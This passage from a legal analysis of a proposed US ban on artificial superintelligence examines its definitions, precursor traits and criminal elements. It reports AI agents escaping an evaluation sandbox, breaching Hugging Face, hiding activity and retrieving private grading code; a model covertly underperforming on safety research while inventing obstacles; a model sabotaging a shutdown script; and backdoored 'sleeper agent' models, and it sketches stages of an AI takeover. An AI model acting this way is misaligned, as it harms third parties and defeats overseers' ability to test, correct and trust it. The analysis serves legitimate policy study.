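|---|---|---|---|
| Median adult | 9 | Illegal | Illegal |
| Competent professional in each domain | 6 | Illegal | Legal |
| Best human in each domain | 3 | Legal | Legal |

The system's abilities are the same in every row. Under the bill's "most", it is clearly illegal compared with the median adult and clearly legal compared with the best humans. The comparison with professionals is so close that small choices by the examiners decide whether the system is legal. If they treat writing, persuasion and foreign languages as one domain, the system leads in four domains out of eight, which is not "most", so it becomes legal. It also becomes legal if doctors persuade the examiners that its rare but serious blunders in medicine outweigh its higher average score, because it then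 leads in five domains out of ten.

The phrase "exceeds humans" is also ambiguous between beating the best human in each field and beating every individual overall. The world's best lawyer, if about average at everything else, would beat the system in law and visual perception but lose in the other eight domains. The same would be true of the best teacher. No single person beats the system in more than a few domains, so in one sense it already exceeds everyone alive, even though human champions beat it in seven of the ten.

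The September wording would have covered even more systems. If the system also ties with the best humans in medicine and persuasion, it matches or exceeds them in five domains, half of those tested, which could well be "a broad range". Under the introduced text, ties do not count, so the system remains legal by that comparison.

### How current systems compare

Real test results are harder to classify than these invented ones. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) compared a diagnostic system called MAI-DxO with practising doctors on hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. Each case opened with a short description of the patient, and the system or the doctor asked questions and ordered tests before settling on a diagnosis. MAI-DxO diagnosed 80 to 85.5 per cent of cases correctly, depending on its settings, and the doctors about 20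 per cent.

MAI-DxO's lead over the doctors was large, but the test conditions favoured it. The doctors were generalists working without colleagues, textbooks or search engines, whereas a hospital would send many of these cases to specialists. The researchers used only difficult cases, so the result is weak evidence about everyday practice. Microsoft announced the work under the title *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, but a lead in one domain would not make MAI-DxO superintelligence under the bill.

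*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025) measured how far people's opinions moved when they debated online against either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had a few personal facts about its opponent, such as age and political leaning, it was the more persuasive debater in 64 per cent of the cases where human and machine differed. Without those facts, it had no clear lead. The researchers recruited ordinary people online as the human debaters, so the experiment helps compare GPT-4 with the median adult but not with professional campaigners.

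Scores also depend on how often a system must succeed. *τ-bench* (Yao et al., 2024) tested whether AI agents could follow a shop's written rules while handling requests from simulated customers, such as returning an order. GPT-4o, then one of the best models, completed about 61 per cent of the retail tasks on a single try. When it had to succeed on all eight tries at the same task, its score fell below 25 per cent.

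Newer models do far better on such tasks, but examiners would still have to choose between the two ways of scoring. A prosecutor would prefer scoring on a single try and a defence lawyer on eight, and the reported definition does not specify which to use.

Each of these studies covers a single field or kind of question, while the bill needs a judgement about cognitive ability as a whole. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, October 2025) attempts one, and the Center for AI Safety presented the paper to general readers in *AI Safety Newsletter #64*. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It gives equal weight to ten broad abilities from a psychological theory of human intelligence, including mathematics, working memory, visual processing and speed. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, scored 27 per cent, and GPT-5,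 from August 2025, scored 57 per cent.

GPT-5 scored 57 per cent overall but earned full marks in only two of the ten domains: mathematics, and reading and writing. It scored nothing for storing new long-term memories and earned partial marks in the other seven. The overall score therefore does not mean that GPT-5 equals people in most domains. GPT-5 is well over a year old, and the leading models of late 2026 would very probably score higher.

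Even a perfect score would do little to show whether S. 5493 covers a system, because the scale stops at the level of a well-educated adult and cannot measure how far a system exceeds it. A model that only just earned full marks in mathematics would get the same ten points as one that surpassed every mathematician alive. The scale can still show that a system has not yet reached AGI.

On this evidence, the leading systems probably already beat the median adult at most written, knowledge-based work, at least on a single try. Only the diagnosis study compares AI with professionals, and its conditions favoured the AI. To show that the leading systems exceed professionals in most domains, a prosecutor would need studies from many more fields, preferably with agreed rules about tools and reliability.

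### The case for expert judgement

Congress could remove many of these ambiguities by writing an exam into the law, with a list of subjects and a passing score. But a company could train its model to fall just short or to give wrong answers on purpose, and the questions would soon be out of date. A defender of the bill could reasonably argue that courts should instead apply a general standard and hear experts on all the evidence, including results from modified versions and repeated trials.

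Courts already judge inventions and conduct by comparison with imaginary people. In patent law, an invention must not be obvious to a person of ordinary skill in its field, and judges use expert testimony to work out how much such a person would know. In a malpractice case, the question is usually what a reasonably competent doctor would have done. Nobody can measure either standard exactly, but courts can still apply them, partly because each decided case gives guidance for the next.

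A standard of this kind would also handle extreme cases well. No reasonable expert would say that a spam filter exceeds human cognition in most domains, and few would hesitate to say it of a system that reliably outperformed the best specialists in every science and profession by a large margin. A court could classify such a system without knowing exactly how many domains there are.

The leading systems of 2026 lie between these extremes, and the bill is mainly about them. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review of terms for powerful AI, seeks to clarify this vocabulary because the choice of terms affects how people draft laws. The patent and malpractice standards also specify a comparison group, a skilled worker in the field or a competent doctor, while the human-comparison test as reported says only "human". Specifying the group would remove the largest uncertainty in the worked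 example and still let experts weigh reliability and tools.

Patent and malpractice disputes are also normally civil cases, in which a mistaken judgement means someone loses money or a patent. Expert judgement would suit the charter system, because the department could question a developer, commission more tests and revise its decision before a system reached the public. Expert judgement is harder to defend as the basis for a prison sentence, when experts might disagree about whether the defendant's system was ahead in five domains or six.

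## Capacity to disempower humanity, and the six precursor characteristics

S. 5493 could ban an AI system even if it trails human professionals in most fields. Under the second half of the bill's definition, as reported in Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), a system would count as superintelligence if it had "sufficient capabilities to plan and execute the destruction or disempowerment of humanity". The bill would also ban a system that showed any one of six precursor characteristics, however weak it was otherwise. Probably nobody has yet built a system that meets the disempowerment test, but developers have already found several of the precursor characteristics in their own models.

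### What the disempowerment test covers

Disempowering humanity means taking away people's control over their future, without necessarily killing them. Writers on AI risk usually imagine a system that gains enough computers, money and weapons that no government can overrule it or switch it off. The words "plan and execute" limit the test to deliberate action. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower route, in which people hand one job after another to AI until governments and employers no longer need them. No system has to plan that outcome, so the test probably wouldn't cover it, though people might lose just as much control.

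A system can meet the disempowerment test without being generally superior to humans. *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Ganglani, 2026) gives the example of a narrow model that can design a pathogen. This fits Ganglani's own paraphrase, AI "capable of causing" a catastrophe, better than it fits the reported wording. A program that only produces a genome does no planning, and someone else must make and release the virus. A better example is a system that excels at hacking, persuasion and managing long projects but is mediocre at law, medicine, mathematics and teaching. It would not meet the human-comparison test, but it might have the skills that matter most for seizing power.

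Conversely, a program might exceed people in most domains, and answer scientific questions better than any specialist, but be unable to carry out a plan or pursue a goal beyond a single answer.

The one-page summary by Sanders and Casar mentioned disempowerment but not destruction, and added "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". This clause made the test much wider. Americans are about four per cent of humanity, and spreading false rumours about an election can undermine a government without coming close to overthrowing it, so a good propaganda program might have qualified. Neither Fortune nor Stan mentions the clause in describing the introduced bill. If the sponsors dropped it, they improved the test considerably.

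### Why nobody can test it by trial

Examiners cannot test whether a model could destroy humanity by asking it to try, as they could with writing contracts, because a successful test would destroy humanity. They would have to test smaller abilities separately and infer what the system could do with all of them.

Suppose a takeover requires a system to reach the internet unnoticed, copy itself to computers its developer does not control, obtain money, stay hidden, and disable whatever could stop it. If tests suggest an 80 per cent chance of success at each of these five stages, and the stages are independent, the chance of completing all five is about 33 per cent (0.8^5). If the chance at each stage is 50 per cent, the overall chance falls to about 3 per cent (0.5^5).

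The reported definition does not specify how likely success must be for capabilities to be "sufficient". A defence lawyer could argue that a system which would fail 97 times in 100 does not have sufficient capabilities. A prosecutor could reply that a 3 per cent chance of losing control of the world is intolerable, and that the system might try more than once. If the attempts were independent, fifty of them would give about an 80 per cent chance of at least one success, but an early failure would probably alert people and make later attempts harder.

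The answer also depends on what access examiners assume the model has. A model on a computer with no network connection can do little except try to persuade the people who read its output. The same model could do far more with internet access, a bank account and ten thousand copies of itself working together. If an army connected it to armed drones, it could do more still without any retraining.

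The capacity to disempower humanity depends just as much on defences. If software companies fixed the weaknesses that a model could exploit, the model would become less dangerous. It might become more dangerous if a country connected its power grid to AI. A developer could therefore start or stop possessing superintelligence because of what other people did.

Examiners could consider only the access that the developer has given the system. This would be fairer to developers, but it could miss the danger from a model that escapes or is stolen. If examiners instead assumed that a system had every connection it might someday obtain, they could classify fairly ordinary agents as superintelligence. A court would need a standard between these extremes, such as the access that a system could realistically gain despite its developer's precautions.

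*Safety Cases* (Clymer and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four arguments a developer can make that an AI system will not cause a catastrophe: the system is unable to, controls would stop it, it is trustworthy despite its abilities, or credible AI advisers judge it to be safe. Under the disempowerment test, the natural argument would be inability. Arguing that the system is trustworthy would not help, and pointing to controls would help only if the court counted them among the defences that a system must overcome.

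### The precursor rule

According to Reason, the bill defines a precursor characteristic as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and then lists six. It forbids systems that display even one of them. Press accounts of the introduced text identify five:

- the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate the process" of AI research and development, which comes first in the bill
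- the ability to circumvent restrictions to hack into computers
- the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- the capacity to deceive humans
- the capacity of a system to modify its own functions

Reason quotes the research trait and also names hacking. Roll Call reports three more traits but puts only "uplift" in quotation marks, so the exact wording and order of most of the list are uncertain. The missing sixth trait may be resistance to being switched off. In its September announcement, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office mentioned "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands" among the things the bill would ban.

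The accounts also leave it unclear whether the list is complete. Reason describes a ban on systems with a "listed" trait, which suggests that prosecutors could not add a seventh. Roll Call writes that the characteristics "would include" three of those above, as if they were examples. In American statutes, a definition that uses "means" is normally complete, while one that uses "includes" normally gives examples. In 1941 the Supreme Court said that "including" introduces "an illustrative application of the general principle".

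If the six traits were only examples, the ban would cover any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. That would set hardly any limit, since even skill at mathematics or a better memory could lead to it. The list is more likely to be exhaustive, given that Reason describes the prohibition as applying to "those traits". An exhaustive list would also be much safer for developers, who could at least check a system against six items.

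Even with a closed list, the phrase "could lead to" requires only a possibility rather than a probability, which raises a constitutional problem of fair notice. The phrase also describes the characteristic, not the particular system. If deception in general could lead to superintelligence, a small program that deceives people might be illegal even though that program could never lead to superintelligence itself.

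### Automating AI research

The research trait is most clearly connected to superintelligence. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines what might happen if AI took over improving AI software. A company could soon run far more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. Better AI would then speed up the research that produces better AI, but further improvements would also get harder as researchers used up the easiest ideas.

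A simple model shows how these two forces interact. Let S be the quality of AI software, measured by how much useful research it can do, and I the total research done so far. Suppose that S is proportional to I^r, where r measures how much software improves as research accumulates. If AI does all the research, its pace is proportional to S, so

dI/dt = k × I^r

where k is a constant. When r is greater than 1, each doubling of software quality takes less time than the one before. With r = 1.2, it takes about 11 per cent less time, and progress runs away. With r = 0.8, each doubling takes about 19 per cent longer, and progress slows even though no human is needed. Nobody knows r with much confidence, and shortages of computing power could slow progress in either case. The trait could lead to superintelligence, but it is far from certain to.

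There is strong evidence that AI already speeds up AI research. Reason cites an estimate from early November 2026 by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. On clearly specified tasks, METR found, Anthropic's models were getting better roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. If AI accounted for more than half of the extra speed, progress without it would have been less than 1.5 times the old rate, which means AI raised the pace by at least a third.

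*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested skill at choosing experiments. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 worked on eight open-ended AI research tasks. It designed experiments, which a fixed coding agent ran, and drew conclusions from them. Compared with the best attempt on each task among 24 human experts, Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient in its use of experimental computing power. This efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

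Neither result shows that AI can do the whole job of a research laboratory. TasteVal leaves out much of what researchers do, such as deciding which problems a company should work on, and METR measured progress at a company that still employs many people. Whether the models have the banned trait depends on whether "automate" refers to the entire process or some part of it.

Even a large amount of partial automation can produce a modest overall gain. If AI performs a fraction f of the work s times as fast, and people do the rest at their old speed, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

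1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If AI does 60 per cent of a company's research work five times as fast, the research as a whole goes about 1.9 times as fast, because people still do the other 40 per cent at the original speed. An official could truthfully say that the company had automated most of its research, that it had nearly doubled its pace, or that it still depended heavily on people. The bill gives no figure for "greatly" and, as reported, no minimum share of the work for "automate".

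The broad reading is hard to accept because, if automating any piece of AI research is enough, the ban would cover many simple programs. For years, engineers have used programs that try thousands of training settings and keep the best. The ban would also cover AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that writes and tests algorithms. In 2025 the company reported that AlphaEvolve had cut the training time of its Gemini models by about one per cent. It automated a piece of AI research without greatly accelerating the whole.

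It would also be difficult to build a system that could help with the medical breakthroughs the sponsors want but not with AI research. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* notes that scientists in many fields are looking for ways to speed up their work with AI. A model that writes code, designs experiments and analyses results for a cancer laboratory can usually do the same for an AI laboratory.

### Recursive self-improvement without a definition

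The bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it, as Reason points out. The term usually means that AI designs and builds better AI, which then does the same. Ganglani describes it instead as a system improving its own design "without human intervention". If Anthropic used one model to design its successor and engineers approved every step, this would fit the usual meaning quite well but not Ganglani's.

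Ganglani rightly says that self-improvement comes in degrees, and counts an automated search for better training settings as a weak form. But the lack of a definition of recursive self-improvement probably does less harm in S. 5493 than it seems to. If the term appears only in a heading or an explanatory passage, prosecutors would rely on the research trait, which has its own wording. The omission would matter far more in a separate ban on recursive self-improvement like the one Casar has proposed, where the term might define the crime.

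### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best evidence on the hacking trait comes from an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing its agents' cybersecurity skills in an environment meant to isolate them. METR (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 1,200 agents had communicated on a message board OpenAI had not approved. About 700 joined an attack that breached Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models.

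The agents also tried to hide what they were doing. According to Axios, they acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions. Sanders's office quotes one message, "We should obey collective", and says that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. Axios described the attack as a search for answers to the assignment, but METR's investigation suggests a slightly different aim, which was mainly to learn how OpenAI would score them.

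*AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's report that on 19 July five agents also built on other agents' work to run commands on research computers at their own developer. They changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code, and OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot".

The hacking trait is hard to read in a way that excludes these agents, because they got around both the limits OpenAI had placed on them and Hugging Face's security. OpenAI ran the agents, they shared information, and together they did what the bill describes, though a defence lawyer might argue that each agent was a separate system and that none did this alone. The trait would be almost useless if a developer could avoid the ban by dividing one attack among hundreds of copies.

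The trait may be too broad in another way. Companies pay security testers to break into their networks and report the weaknesses, and AI now does some of this work. In 2025 XBOW, an automated security tester, topped the American leaderboard on HackerOne, a site that rewards people for reporting flaws. XBOW circumvents restrictions to hack into computers, usually with the owner's permission. If the trait covers any system capable of this, with or without permission, the ban would remove a tool that defenders use to find weaknesses before criminals do.

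The bill could mean only that a system escapes its own developer's restrictions in order to hack, which would cover the July agents and exclude XBOW. The phrase in the press accounts fits both this reading and the broader one.

### Help with weapons

To measure uplift, an examiner compares what people can do with and without a model. If 5 per cent of a group can complete a dangerous design using textbooks and search engines, and 8 per cent can with a model's help, the uplift is three percentage points, or 60 per cent in relative terms. The reported wording doesn't specify how much uplift is too much, what other help the comparison group should have, or whether the people tested should be novices or trained scientists.

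Anthropic has one danger threshold for help with chemical or biological weapons that people already know how to make, and a higher one for novel weapons. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the company treated the model as reaching the lower threshold. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2, a more advanced model, had not reached the higher one. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with that judgement but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

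Anthropic's lower threshold does not by itself concede that a model has the trait, though a prosecutor could argue that it does. Companies may treat a model as dangerous because they cannot rule the danger out, and a good safety policy encourages them to do so. If such caution became evidence of a crime, a company would have reason to wait for clearer proof before adding safeguards.

Experimental evidence is less alarming. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models of mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether people completed a core set of biology tasks. But those models are now more than a year old, and the trial tested the handling of cells and liquids, while the trait, as Roll Call reports it, concerns weapon design. A model might greatly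 improve a design even if its user lacked the skill to make the weapon.

Specialised models are a difficult case. In 2025 researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford used Evo, a model trained on DNA, to design working viruses that infect bacteria. Doctors may someday use such viruses against infections that resist antibiotics. The sponsors may have had such work in mind when they warned about AI-made viruses. Training Evo took far fewer than 10^25 operations, so the pause would not affect it. The precursor ban might affect it if the ability to design a harmless virus counts as the capacity to help design a harmful one.

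### Deceiving humans

In Roll Call's account, the word "capacity" applies to deception as well as to weapons, which could make the trait very broad. Any good language model can write a convincing falsehood when a user asks for one, such as a liar's dialogue for a novel or a cover story for a surprise party. Pluribus, a poker program that researchers built in 2019, bluffs well enough to beat professional players. If the capacity to deceive were enough by itself, Pluribus and almost every chatbot would be illegal.

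The sponsors are presumably worried about systems that mislead the people responsible for them. OpenAI published evidence of such behaviour on 4 November 2026 in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*. Staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles during some safety research. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10 per cent of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research and about 16 per cent when OpenAI presented it as research into stronger capabilities. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

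The behaviour is good evidence that a current model can mislead its developer, though OpenAI did not find its exact cause. A worse score alone would not prove deception, because a model might find one kind of task harder, but OpenAI matched the tasks to reduce that problem. The model also invented obstacles, which gave the reader a false explanation for its failures, and the company's monitors mostly missed the behaviour.

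The drop in performance was associated with the model's ethical doubts, and OpenAI said that an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors. A law against deception could usefully encourage companies to train models to refuse openly. But a model that learned to always refuse openly might still have the capacity to deceive, and the reported wording makes no allowance for companies whose models can deceive but don't.

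The same behaviour weakens the tests for every other trait. If a model covertly underperforms on a test of its hacking or biology skills, examiners may wrongly conclude that it lacks them.

### Self-modification and shutdown

Software can change itself in ways that range from trivial to very serious. A spam filter that retrains itself every night changes its own parameters, but its function is still only to sort mail. An agent that writes itself a new program for reading medical images has arguably gained a function. An agent that deletes the code that reports to a supervisor has modified itself in the way people fear most.

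The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a borderline case. It is a coding agent that repeatedly rewrites its own code and keeps versions that perform well. Its score on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, rose from 20 to 50 per cent. The agent changed only the program around its language model, not the model itself. A system with this trait has therefore existed since 2025 if "functions" includes that program, but this agent doesn't qualify if the word refers only to the model's parameters.

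Coding companies routinely use their agents to improve the agents' next version, usually with a programmer reviewing the changes. It is unclear whether such an agent modifies its own functions or only suggests changes that a person makes. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill avoids most of these cases because its version of the trait is narrower. Legisletter's *S. 2938* summarises it as the potential to "self-modify to circumvent human control", which excludes an agent that adds an image reader with its owner's approval. The Sanders–Casar trait, as Roll Call and Stan report it, is not limited to changes that circumvent human control.

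Current systems may also have shown resistance to shutdown, if that is the remaining trait. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes sabotaged a script that would have switched it off before it finished a set of problems. It occasionally did so even when it had been instructed to allow the shutdown. The setting was artificial, and the model could not have kept itself running for long against a determined engineer. A ban on the capacity to subvert shutdown commands might still apply, because sabotaging the script is a way of subverting such a command.

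### Would the bill ban AI that people already use?

Del Schlangen argues in Reason that, based on the sponsors' own statements, the bill would outlaw systems that leading laboratories are developing today. In their September press release, Sanders and Casar said that present models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are among the six precursor characteristics, and one is enough for the ban to apply. Schlangen accepts that people could dispute whether the doubling METR found amounts to "greatly" accelerating research, but the word "automate" has no such qualifier.

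The press release alone does not prove this. Sponsors often describe a danger more loosely than a statute does, and a court would go by the statutory text and the abilities of the particular system. "Automate research" might mean automating a few experiments, while the bill refers to "the process" of AI research and development. Schlangen's argument about the research trait depends on reading "automate" broadly.

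His argument about hacking barely depends on the press release. In the July attack, OpenAI agents in an internal evaluation got around restrictions and entered another company's computers. This does not establish that every public product has the same ability, but the ban covers possession and internal use as well as release, so OpenAI would have been in breach even without releasing those agents.

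The sponsors could answer that they intend the result Schlangen describes. Casar said in September that some models were already "so powerful they cannot be properly controlled" and that Congress should ban such systems immediately. On this view, current models display the traits because they are already too dangerous.

That answer is hard to reconcile with the charter system. If the ability to hack or to automate part of AI research permanently disqualified a system, the department would have few useful frontier models left to approve. A comparison with the median adult would create the same problem.

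Removing the dangerous abilities might solve some of this, and the bill's sponsors expect the new department to supervise such removal, but it is hard to do thoroughly. Łucki and colleagues (2024) showed in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that a small amount of further training could restore hazardous knowledge that developers had tried to remove from a model. Some of the traits are also hard to separate from ordinary skills. For example, a model that can find security flaws in order to repair them has most of what it needs to exploit them.

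### Would waiting for superintelligence be too late?

Supporters of the bill can reply that a ban must apply before anyone builds superintelligence. According to Resistbot's September petition *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that by the time experts can prove a system is superintelligent, it may be too late to act.

Recent progress makes the concern reasonable. If the efficiency that Jaffe and Sherburn measured kept doubling every three months, it would grow sixteenfold in a year, and an investigation and trial could easily take longer than a year. The rate may not continue, and efficiency at choosing experiments is only one part of intelligence, but a legislature that demanded proof of superintelligence before acting could well be several generations of models behind.

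This is a good argument for acting early, but not for permanently banning all six traits. The pause and the charter system also apply before superintelligence exists, and they let a regulator respond to what it learns. The precursor ban helps mainly where those measures fail, for example when a company builds a dangerous system with less than 10^25 operations. To justify a permanent ban, supporters would also have to show that no future safeguards could make a system with one of the traits acceptable.

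The danger of waiting for superintelligence is also a much better reason to restrict some traits than others. Automated AI research could directly produce superintelligence, and resistance to shutdown could prevent people from stopping it. Deception would make it harder to notice, although a poker program's bluffing would not. Help with weapons is dangerous whether or not superintelligence ever arrives, and a model could give a great deal of it without bringing superintelligence any closer, so Congress would need a different reason to restrict such a model, and it may have good ones.

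Schlangen's objection and the sponsors' reply are both strongest on the research trait, because it is the most plausible route to superintelligence and AI companies already depend on models that partly have it. A strict ban would take those models away from researchers working to make AI safer as well as those working to make it more powerful. A ban limited to full automation would leave the models legal, but regulators would then have to recognise when human researchers were no longer needed for the work.

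## What a prosecutor would have to prove

A prosecutor would have to prove that the accused did something the bill forbids, that the bill covers both the system and the accused, and that the accused had the required state of mind (*mens rea*). The jury must find each of these elements of the offence beyond a reasonable doubt, so reasonable doubt about any one of them is enough to acquit. Showing that a model has one of the six traits would therefore not be enough to convict anyone.

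The jury must also be unanimous, and a list of six traits could make that difficult. Suppose half the jurors think a model can deceive people but cannot hack, and the other half think the reverse. In *Richardson v. United States* (1999), the Supreme Court held that jurors in a drug case had to agree on which violations made up the "series" that the statute required. But jurors may disagree about the means by which someone committed a single crime. The divided jury could convict only if a court treated the traits as different means of committing one offence.

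### The prohibited acts

Reason reports that the bill prohibits developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with a precursor characteristic. The one-page summary by Sanders and Casar had mentioned only developing and deploying, so the sponsors seem to have added possession and funding before they introduced the bill. Stan describes the ban on superintelligence itself as covering building and deployment. All four prohibitions probably apply to superintelligence too, because it would be strange to let people keep one while forbidding them to keep a weaker system that might lead to it.

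"Develop" covers the companies the sponsors have in mind, but it is unclear how small a contribution would count. Thousands of people may contribute to a large model, including engineers, contractors who write sample answers, and volunteers who maintain free software the company uses. The state-of-mind requirement would protect most of them, because they know little about what the finished model can do.

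Possession covers people who had no part in building the system. In criminal law, a person can possess something without holding it, by having the power and the intention to control it. A company therefore possesses a model it stores on rented servers. Someone who talks to a chatbot over the internet does not possess the model, because its files stay with the company and the user cannot copy, change or delete them.

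The ban on funding would apply to investors and donors who never work with the software. The ban on deployment, which includes internal use, might also apply to a business that doesn't possess the model, such as a bank that puts another company's chatbot on its website.

The summary also sets penalties for anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the bans and the pause. The United States has no general federal law against attempting a crime, so an attempt is a federal crime only if a statute covers it. Suppose a start-up sets out to build an AI that can replace all human AI researchers, trains it for six months and fails. If the main offence requires a finished system with that ability, only a ban on attempts would cover the start-up.

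Circumvention would cover schemes that technically comply with the rules. One company might divide a training run among five subsidiaries so that each stays below 10^25 operations. Without a rule against circumvention, it might have a decent argument that no single developer crossed the threshold. Another company might train a model to hide its hacking skill during official tests, but it would probably have violated the ban anyway by possessing a model that can hack.

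### Who is covered and who is exempt

In federal statutes, "person" normally includes companies and other organisations as well as individuals. A company is generally guilty of a federal crime if an employee commits it within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit, so the company and the employee can both face charges for the same training run.

It is less clear whether the ban would cover government agencies. Courts usually presume that "person" excludes the federal government, as the Supreme Court did in *Return Mail v. Postal Service* (2019), a patent case. On that presumption, the Defense Department could build a banned system even without an express exemption, though a private contractor working for it would still count as a person. But the presumption can be overcome. In *Nardone v. United States* (1937), the Court held that a law providing that "no person"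 could intercept telephone calls applied to federal agents. A judge might well read the ban the same way, since it is meant to prevent the destruction of humanity and a superintelligence would be no safer if the government owned it.

The September summary contains no exemption for safety research, the military or existing models, and Roll Call reports none in the introduced text. This could affect safety researchers most, because they sometimes give models dangerous traits in order to study them. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training often failed to remove the behaviour. These researchers would have had no defence based on state of mind, because they intended to make the models deceptive.

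The bill would also need to protect people who are getting rid of a banned system. A ban on possession implies that owners must give up their systems, but an owner would still possess one while waiting for the new department to supervise its destruction, and the department's inspector might possess it afterwards. The federal chemical weapons statute expressly exempts government agencies and authorised people who hold a weapon until its destruction, as well as an otherwise blameless person who tries to destroy or seize one in an emergency. S. 5493 could include similar exemptions.

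Without such protection, reporting a system could amount to confessing to a crime. An individual could refuse to report by invoking the Fifth Amendment privilege against self-incrimination, but companies do not have that privilege.

### From purpose to negligence

American lawyers usually describe states of mind with four terms from the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962. The Code is a template for legislatures, not a federal law, but federal courts often borrow its definitions. The table applies the four terms to a developer whose new AI model turns out to be able to hack into computers.

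| State of mind | What it requires | The developer |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Wanting to bring something about | Trains the model in order to make it hack |
| Knowledge | Being practically certain of it | Wants a coding assistant, but is practically certain that it will also be able to hack |
| Recklessness | Consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk | Reads a credible warning that the model may be able to hack, and continues without good reason |
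| Negligence | Failing to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed | Never considers hacking, though a competent developer would have |

Recklessness requires that the developer was aware of the risk, while negligence requires only that they should have been. Under the Code, both also require a gross departure from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave, so an ordinary mistake is not enough for either.

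The word "unjustifiable" lets a jury consider why someone took the risk. A surgeon who performs a dangerous operation on a patient who would otherwise die takes a substantial but justifiable risk. An AI developer might argue that a model's value for cancer research justified a small chance that it would have a banned trait. The sponsors would probably answer that Congress had already weighed the benefits when it banned the trait. A court might accept that answer for a system known to have the trait, but the answer would be less convincing if there was only a chance that the system would have it.

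How much risk is "substantial" depends partly on how bad the outcome would be. Few people would board a plane with a one per cent chance of crashing, but most would accept the same chance of scratching their car. In S. 5493, however, the relevant risk is presumably that the system meets a definition, not that it will kill anyone. A model that bluffs at poker and a model that could seize power could both have a banned trait, but the seriousness of the second is no reason to treat a small chance of making the first as substantial.

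### The level the bill requires

Reason reports that S. 5493 requires only recklessness, so a prosecutor would not have to prove that the accused wanted to break the law or knew that the system had a banned trait. Negligence would not be enough. Reason's report does not distinguish among the four acts, which suggests that recklessness is enough for possessing or funding a system as well as for developing one. Cappelletti writes that the maximum prison term would apply "in some cases", so the bill may punish some violations more severely than others.

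To prove an attempt, a prosecutor would probably have to show that the defendant intended to commit the crime and took a substantial step towards it, even if recklessness would be enough for the completed crime. The failed start-up above meets this standard because it set out to automate AI research, but a company that was merely indifferent to that possibility does not. "Circumvent" also suggests deliberate avoidance of a rule, though Congress could define it otherwise.

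Reason also singles out policymakers at federally chartered AI companies in its discussion of the penalties, presumably meaning the directors and executives who decide what a company builds. It makes sense for the law to single them out, because they can stop a dangerous project and the engineers below them often cannot. But a special rule for policymakers could simply identify them as possible defendants, or it could hold them liable for violations they failed to prevent. The second would be much harsher, and a court would want clear wording before convicting a policymaker who had not personally been reckless.

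### Knowing the facts and knowing the definition

Three Supreme Court cases help to determine whether the accused must have been aware only of what the system could do, or also that those abilities might meet the bill's definition. All three concerned knowledge or intent, so a court would have to adapt them to recklessness.

In *Staples v. United States* (1994), police found a rifle that someone had altered to fire automatically, which made it a machine gun under federal law. Its owner, Harold Staples, said it had never fired automatically for him. The statute mentioned no state of mind, but the Court held that the government had to prove he knew the rifle could fire that way, though not that he knew the law classed it as a machine gun. The Court relied in part on the long tradition of lawful gun ownership and the severity of the penalty, up to ten years in prison.

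AI developers could make a similar argument. Owning software is usually innocent, and a model's abilities may be even harder to detect than a rifle's internal parts. Under *Staples*, adapted to a recklessness standard, a prosecutor would have to prove that the developer was aware of a substantial risk that the model could, for example, hack into computers.

*Rehaif v. United States* (2019) extended this reasoning to the legal status of the accused. Hamid Rehaif came to the United States on a student visa, stayed after his university dismissed him, and fired guns at a shooting range. Federal law punished anyone who "knowingly" violated a ban on gun possession by people unlawfully in the country. The Court held that the government had to prove Rehaif knew both that he had a gun and that he was in the country unlawfully. Immigration status is a legal question, so knowing the facts that make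 an act criminal may sometimes require knowing some law. But the government did not have to prove that Rehaif knew the gun ban existed.

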